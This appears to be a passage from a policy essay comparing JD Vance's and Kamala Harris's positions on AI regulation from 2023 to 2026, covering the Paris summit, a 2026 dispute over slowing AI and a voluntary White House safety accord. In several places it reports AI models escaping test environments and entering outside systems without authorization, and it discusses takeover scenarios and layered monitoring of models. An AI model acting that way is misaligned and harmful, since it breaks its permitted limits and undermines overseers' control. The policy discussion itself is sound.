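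Vance was suspicious of incumbents that ask for regulation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had done so in May 2023, when he proposed to the Senate that the government license powerful models. But companies' lobbyists often opposed regulation. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, told senators in September 2024 that chief executives called for regulation while lobbyists tried to kill or weaken the bills. The fight over California's SB 1047 that year fits his account.

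By May 2025 the public requests had changed too. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that Altman and leaders of Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave pressed the Senate for minimal regulation and maximum government support. Altman now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mostly representing the business and fitting in with the political mood. The incumbents were now asking for roughly what Vance had offered in Paris. Vance's test is a good one, but it applies equally to requests for light regulation and requests for strict rules.

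### Reactions and the summit declaration

Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, called the speech a rebuke to European efforts and saw a "three-way rift" over AI. The AP's analysis, *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), summed up the message to other countries as an invitation to join the "Trump train", from a government that had no problem leaving them behind. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found little in the offer to attract Europeans. Vance wanted them to loosen their rules and improve their power grids, and in return promised a partnership "with no real specifics".

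European leaders accepted part of Vance's argument. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act at the summit as one set of rules in place of 27 national ones, and said that people would have to trust AI before they used it. But she also promised to cut red tape, and Macron too wanted simpler rules. That same week the Commission dropped a draft law on liability for harm caused by AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. A decision of that kind takes longer than a day or two to prepare, so it was probably not a concession to Vance, despite the timing.

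Safety researchers criticized the summit as a whole more than they criticized Vance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had just led an international scientific report on its risks, said the benefits discussed in Paris would come only if governments dealt realistically with the risks of frontier models, which he said the summit had failed to do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said AI systems with the abilities of a country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027. Vance could answer that Amodei runs an incumbent company, but Bengio is a university professor with no large AI company to protect.

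About sixty countries, including France, India, China, Japan and Canada, signed the closing declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union. The declaration is not binding. Its signatories agreed that AI should be inclusive, transparent, safe and environmentally sustainable. They also agreed that countries should avoid concentration in the AI market, a goal Vance might have been expected to support.

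The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The Trump administration gave no detailed explanation, so its reasons are best inferred from the speech, in which Vance asked for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangles it". Britain wanted more on a subject that matters to safety, whereas Vance had come to Paris to argue against the kind of international caution the declaration stood for. Fifteen months earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

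### The interview in Rome

Vance spoke about AI at more length, and less confidently, in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist for the New York Times (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). They spoke in Rome, the day after Vance attended the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV.

His view on jobs had hardly changed since Paris. He said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are now more tellers than when the machines arrived, doing somewhat different work. Teller employment did grow for decades, partly because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, but it has fallen steeply since about 2010 as customers started banking on their phones.

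Vance expected something similar for truck drivers. He thought software would handle the long highway stretches, while drivers would sleep more, do more local delivery and earn higher wages. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, supported him, arguing that AI splits a job into tasks and leaves people the irregular ones, such as navigating loading docks and narrow streets. This argument depends on software staying bad at those tasks. In Paris Vance had said that AI would never replace human beings. In Rome he said he "certainly" hoped that three million truckers would not end up unemployed, and he acknowledged that there were concerns.

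He was more worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He feared that teenagers would form attachments to chatbots designed to keep them hooked, and would then find real people disappointing for having wants and needs. He said AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" here. He also imagined AI-driven attacks on communications in space and a world without cybersecurity, in which no bank account was safe. He mentioned none of this in the Paris speech. The harm he feared for teenagers is the kind of harm to individuals that Harris had included in her full spectrum of AI risk, and Vance had raised a version of it in the Senate.

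Douthat's previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, published that April, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, become far more capable than people within a few years, and either wipe out humanity or leave a small group in permanent control. Vance said he was "worried about this stuff" and had read the paper but not listened to the podcast. He did not say whether he thought the scenario was likely.

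Douthat then asked whether the American government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

This answer goes further than his Paris speech, because Vance treated a pause as a real question and did not dismiss loss of control as hand-wringing. It still follows the speech's reasoning, since competition with China decides the matter. He objects to the United States pausing alone, so his objection would not rule out a pause that both countries could verify. Vance didn't suggest one, but Kokotajlo's team later did. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026) describes the team's plan as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities.

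Another problem with the answer is that Vance assumed the winner of the race would control the AI. Douthat had asked about a case in which AI was escaping control. In that case, a lead over China would be worth much less, because the leading country would have built the system it couldn't stop. Fear of Chinese AI is therefore a good reason to keep racing only if the winner can control what it builds.

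Vance ended the discussion by talking about the Pope. Leo XIV had chosen his name in reference to Leo XIII, who led the Catholic Church's response to the industrial revolution, and had said that the Church would have to respond to AI. Vance said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, at least not fully, but that the Church was. He hoped that Leo would take this on, and when the Pope published an encyclical on AI a year later, Vance called it "profound" (*Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*, 2026). But moral leadership could address only part of what worried Vance, because only a government can force companies to stop hooking teenagers on chatbots.

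Vance was also undecided about who in the United States should write such rules. In June 2025 the comedian Theo Von asked him about a provision in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Vance said he could "go both ways", because he did not want California's progressive rules to control AI, according to Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). He doubted that the provision would survive, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

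## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In 2025, Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be escaping control, which was then a hypothetical question. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safeguards could catch up.

The dispute began on September 12 with an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued that people might lose control of AI and that companies and governments needed time to deal with the risks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), lists his three proposals: independent oversight of how companies develop models, rules for the whole industry, and a global agreement on regulation. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him almost immediately.

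*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four recent cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed recent incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned, warning that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

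Trump rejected the calls. On September 13 he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead in AI, that he wanted it to stay ahead, and that whoever won in AI would win. The next day he called the concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). Congress was in no hurry either, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

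The split did not follow party lines exactly. In Michigan, Republican Senate nominee Mike Rogers wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to halt frontier research.

### Vance's answers

Vance had sounded uneasy about AI before the dispute began. In an interview that Lotz (2026) covered in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford asked him about the end times, and Vance brought up AI companies in his answer. He said he felt "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some of what was happening there. A burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, and he called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic".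 Both examples concern people treating software as a person, which is close to the worry about teenagers and chatbots that he had described in Rome, but neither has much to do with slowing AI development.

On September 14, reporters asked Vance about the executives' warnings. He said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but that Americans shouldn't be scared. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him as saying it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them". He compared their requests to "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had expressed the same suspicion of incumbents in the Senate and in Paris, and he concluded only that the government had to be careful.

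Vance partly withdrew his suspicion of regulatory capture in an interview with the business and technology podcast All-In, which Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported on September 16. Everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest, he said, and "It's not about regulatory capture". He now objected to the remedy, saying that people at the frontier of AI claimed to have built Frankenstein and proposed a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. His answer was "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, they should build the defenses.

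Taken literally, "stop" means more than slowing down. But Vance was asking each company to stop voluntarily, and a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that continue, while the danger hardly changes. Amodei's call for industry-wide rules addresses this problem. Vance had recognized the same problem between countries when he told Douthat that an American pause would be dangerous if China kept going, but he did not apply that reasoning to companies.

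Vance also complained that Anthropic's newest models included what he called a "cyber hacking tool", and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get access. He has a point, because a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them before an attack. But attackers can use the same model, and some will get it if the developer gives it to every applicant who claims to be a defender. Wider access therefore also requires someone to check the applicants.

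Vance spoke again on September 29, after Trump met technology executives at the White House. He complained of "doomerism" and said many Americans thought of Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that turns nuclear weapons on humanity. "That's actually not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He thought the real danger was developers who were careless about their products. He said the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far was their "remarkable ability to enable hackers to hack into systems".

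Vance was right that the cyber risk was already present, but his division between science fiction and hackers leaves out the incidents that had started the argument. In Anthropic's four cases, the models themselves entered systems without authorization. These incidents were small and far from a nuclear war, but they combined the hacking ability that Vance took seriously with the failure of control that he dismissed. That same day, Trump and the executives signed an agreement that treats this problem as real and asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

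### What Vance would have the government do

Vance wanted the government to start with two existing safeguards, competition between companies and product liability law, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, and if it failed, the government could "build it out from there". He accepted that regulations "can actually make us safer" if they were careful and deliberate.

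One advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous. Another is that a startup that harms nobody pays nothing for tests or paperwork, which fits Vance's concern about small companies. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of.

Liability law works badly for the largest risks, however. Courts act after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a disaster would already bankrupt the company, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent one a hundred times as bad. Victims also have to show which product hurt them, which is hard if someone used an AI system to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. The models in the recent incidents were being tested, so product liability law might not apply to them, although other laws could.

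Competition improves safety when customers can judge it. A bank can compare two models' records of leaking data, but it can't tell whether one of them would evade its developer's control under rare conditions. A company that spends three more months looking for such behavior gives its rivals a three-month advantage.

Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called Vance's position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans looking beyond Trump. Vance probably did not invent his unease for a 2028 campaign, since he had spoken of chatbots and predators in 2024 and of AI-driven cyberattacks in 2025. The suspicion is natural, though, because he and Harris are both discussed as presidential candidates for that year. A fairer criticism is that his unease has produced few demands on the companies that a court or an agency could enforce.

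### Harris's call for a slowdown

Harris answered the executives on X at about the same time as Vance. The Turkish journalist Kalaycı (2026) reports in *Kamala Harris, Yapay Zeka Gelişimini Yavaşlatma Çağrısı Yaptı* that she described the frontier of AI as advancing at an alarming speed. She wrote that industry leaders had now backed a responsible slowdown, which the American people and many AI researchers already supported. She praised AI's progress in medicine but warned that without sensible safeguards the technology could escape human control entirely. She also asked Congress to create a federal oversight agency and Trump to seek an international treaty.

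Her claim about the American people goes further than the polling that Colvin cites. In June, about half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, which does not necessarily mean that they want to slow it down.

Other Democrats made similar demands. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in the laboratories and an AI treaty, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania wanted federal rules requiring independent oversight. In California, Newsom signed an order on September 18 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight and "kill switches".

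Harris gave her fullest version on October 14 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, in a speech about alliances that also covered climate change and trade. In the text, published on Substack as *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances* (Harris, 2026), she said that the world had faced no existential risk on the scale of AI's since the arrival of nuclear weapons. She named three dangers:

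- bioweapons that could kill millions of people
- cyberattacks that could paralyze financial, energy and health systems
- loss of control, in which "agents go rogue, untethered to human oversight"

The first two come from her 2023 London speech. The third is new, and she had left it out when the British hosts put it on their agenda. She also used "existential" here in its usual sense. The passage includes nothing like the individual harms she had called existential in London, and it mentions privacy and equal opportunity only as aims of future safeguards.

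Harris's view on the speed of AI development had also changed. Supporting a slowdown means accepting that, for some time, there is a choice between safety and innovation, which she had called a false choice in 2023. She could reply that the models of 2026 are far more dangerous than those of 2023, and the executives who build them were giving the same reason.

Harris wanted the federal government to require "robust oversight", independent monitoring and testing, transparency, and an emergency shut-off. The shut-off is the most specific of these. A company could switch off a model on its own servers, but not a stolen copy or an open-weight model that people have downloaded. The requirement would therefore do little about open models, and for others it would depend on good security.

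She also wanted the United States to work with its allies and "bring China to the table" to slow development and agree on testing standards. According to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), she said at the institute that rivalry should not prevent cooperation on shared risks and called for "healthy and robust competition, but not conflict". Twin Cities News Talk's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) also lists the treaty and the federal oversight body among her proposals.

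### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2026

In Seoul, Harris also criticized the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement from the September 29 meeting. She called its voluntary commitments "not very different from what we initially secured", but said her administration had seen its own as a starting point.

Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. According to Mascellino, the accord asks companies to set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

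| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 by September 2023 | 6 |
| Dangers | Weapons, hacking, control of equipment, self-copying, bias | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, unintended hacking, poor alignment (a model that does not act as its developers intend) |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts help attack the models to find flaws | An outside auditor judges whether the company's controls work |
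| Responsibility inside the company | No set structure | An internal checking team and a board committee |
| Cooperation | A forum for sharing information on dangers | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Information for the public | A report on each significant new model, and watermarks | Not among the four layers |
| Discrimination and privacy | Testing, reporting and research | Not among the four layers |
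| New legal penalties | None | None |

Harris was right about the legal force and roughly right about the most extreme dangers, but the two texts otherwise differ more than she suggested. The accord is stronger on checking whether a company's safeguards work, because the 2023 commitments did not require an auditor to examine them or a director to answer for them. It also covers the frontier models that companies are training and deploying now, while much of the 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The 2023 commitments gave outsiders more information, because customers and journalists could read the promised reports, whereas the accord's auditors report to the board. The accord's four layers also omit most of the everyday harms that Harris had worked to include, so she could have made a stronger case for her own list.

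Her remark about starting points applies better to some of the accord's backers than to its text. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. But according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

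The accord also raises a difficulty under Vance's own test from Paris, whether a rule benefits the people or the incumbent. Its signatories are among the largest companies in the industry, and they will meet to set its standards. Smaller developers did not sign it, but customers and investors may come to expect every company to follow it.

### What the administration did in June

The administration had already gone well beyond self-policing three months before Vance warned against a "massive new regulatory regime". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

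On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The title of a Lawfare piece describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Trump may have had this episode in mind in September, when he wrote that his administration had stopped AI people "like Dario" from doing bad or potentially bad things. He also said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

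The public record doesn't show what part Vance had in the order or the export controls, so neither is evidence of his private views. They are relevant to his argument, however, because he said that regulation should be careful and deliberate, and the government he serves had taken two products off the market without publishing a rule on which models it would stop. Case-by-case decisions of this kind may favor incumbents more than a written standard that applies to everyone would, because a large company can send its chief executive to the White House to negotiate and a startup usually can't.

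### The case against each position

The best objection to Harris is one Vance made earlier, that American restraint may only give China the lead. But if the United States waits for an agreement with China, the slowdown may come too late, and Harris herself says the window for action is closing. Any agreement would also need a way to verify that neither country was secretly training a stronger model. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) criticizes the administration for treating American primacy in technology as a national-security imperative, which lets officials call any slowing of American AI dangerous. This is a fair warning against using China to end every discussion, but a country that slows down alone may still fall behind.

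The worry that a slowdown would entrench the leading firms is weaker, at least for a limit that applies only to frontier models, because such a limit would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. The greater threat to small companies is the cost of oversight and testing, which an exemption like the one in SB 53 would reduce. A newcomer that wanted to overtake the leaders would still reach the same limit.

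The main objection to Vance's position is that he leaves the gravest risks to companies with strong reasons to take them. Harris said in Seoul that a challenge of this size "demands the government's engagement, not abdication". Basu's account of September 29 supports her. While Trump and the executives were agreeing on self-policing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus for its stock offering, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

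Vance could answer that officials make mistakes too, and that a bad rule binds every company at once. This is a reason to write rules narrowly and revise them often, but a less convincing reason to wait for liability and competition to fail before regulating, because the first failure could be catastrophic if it involves a pathogen or a loss of control over AI.
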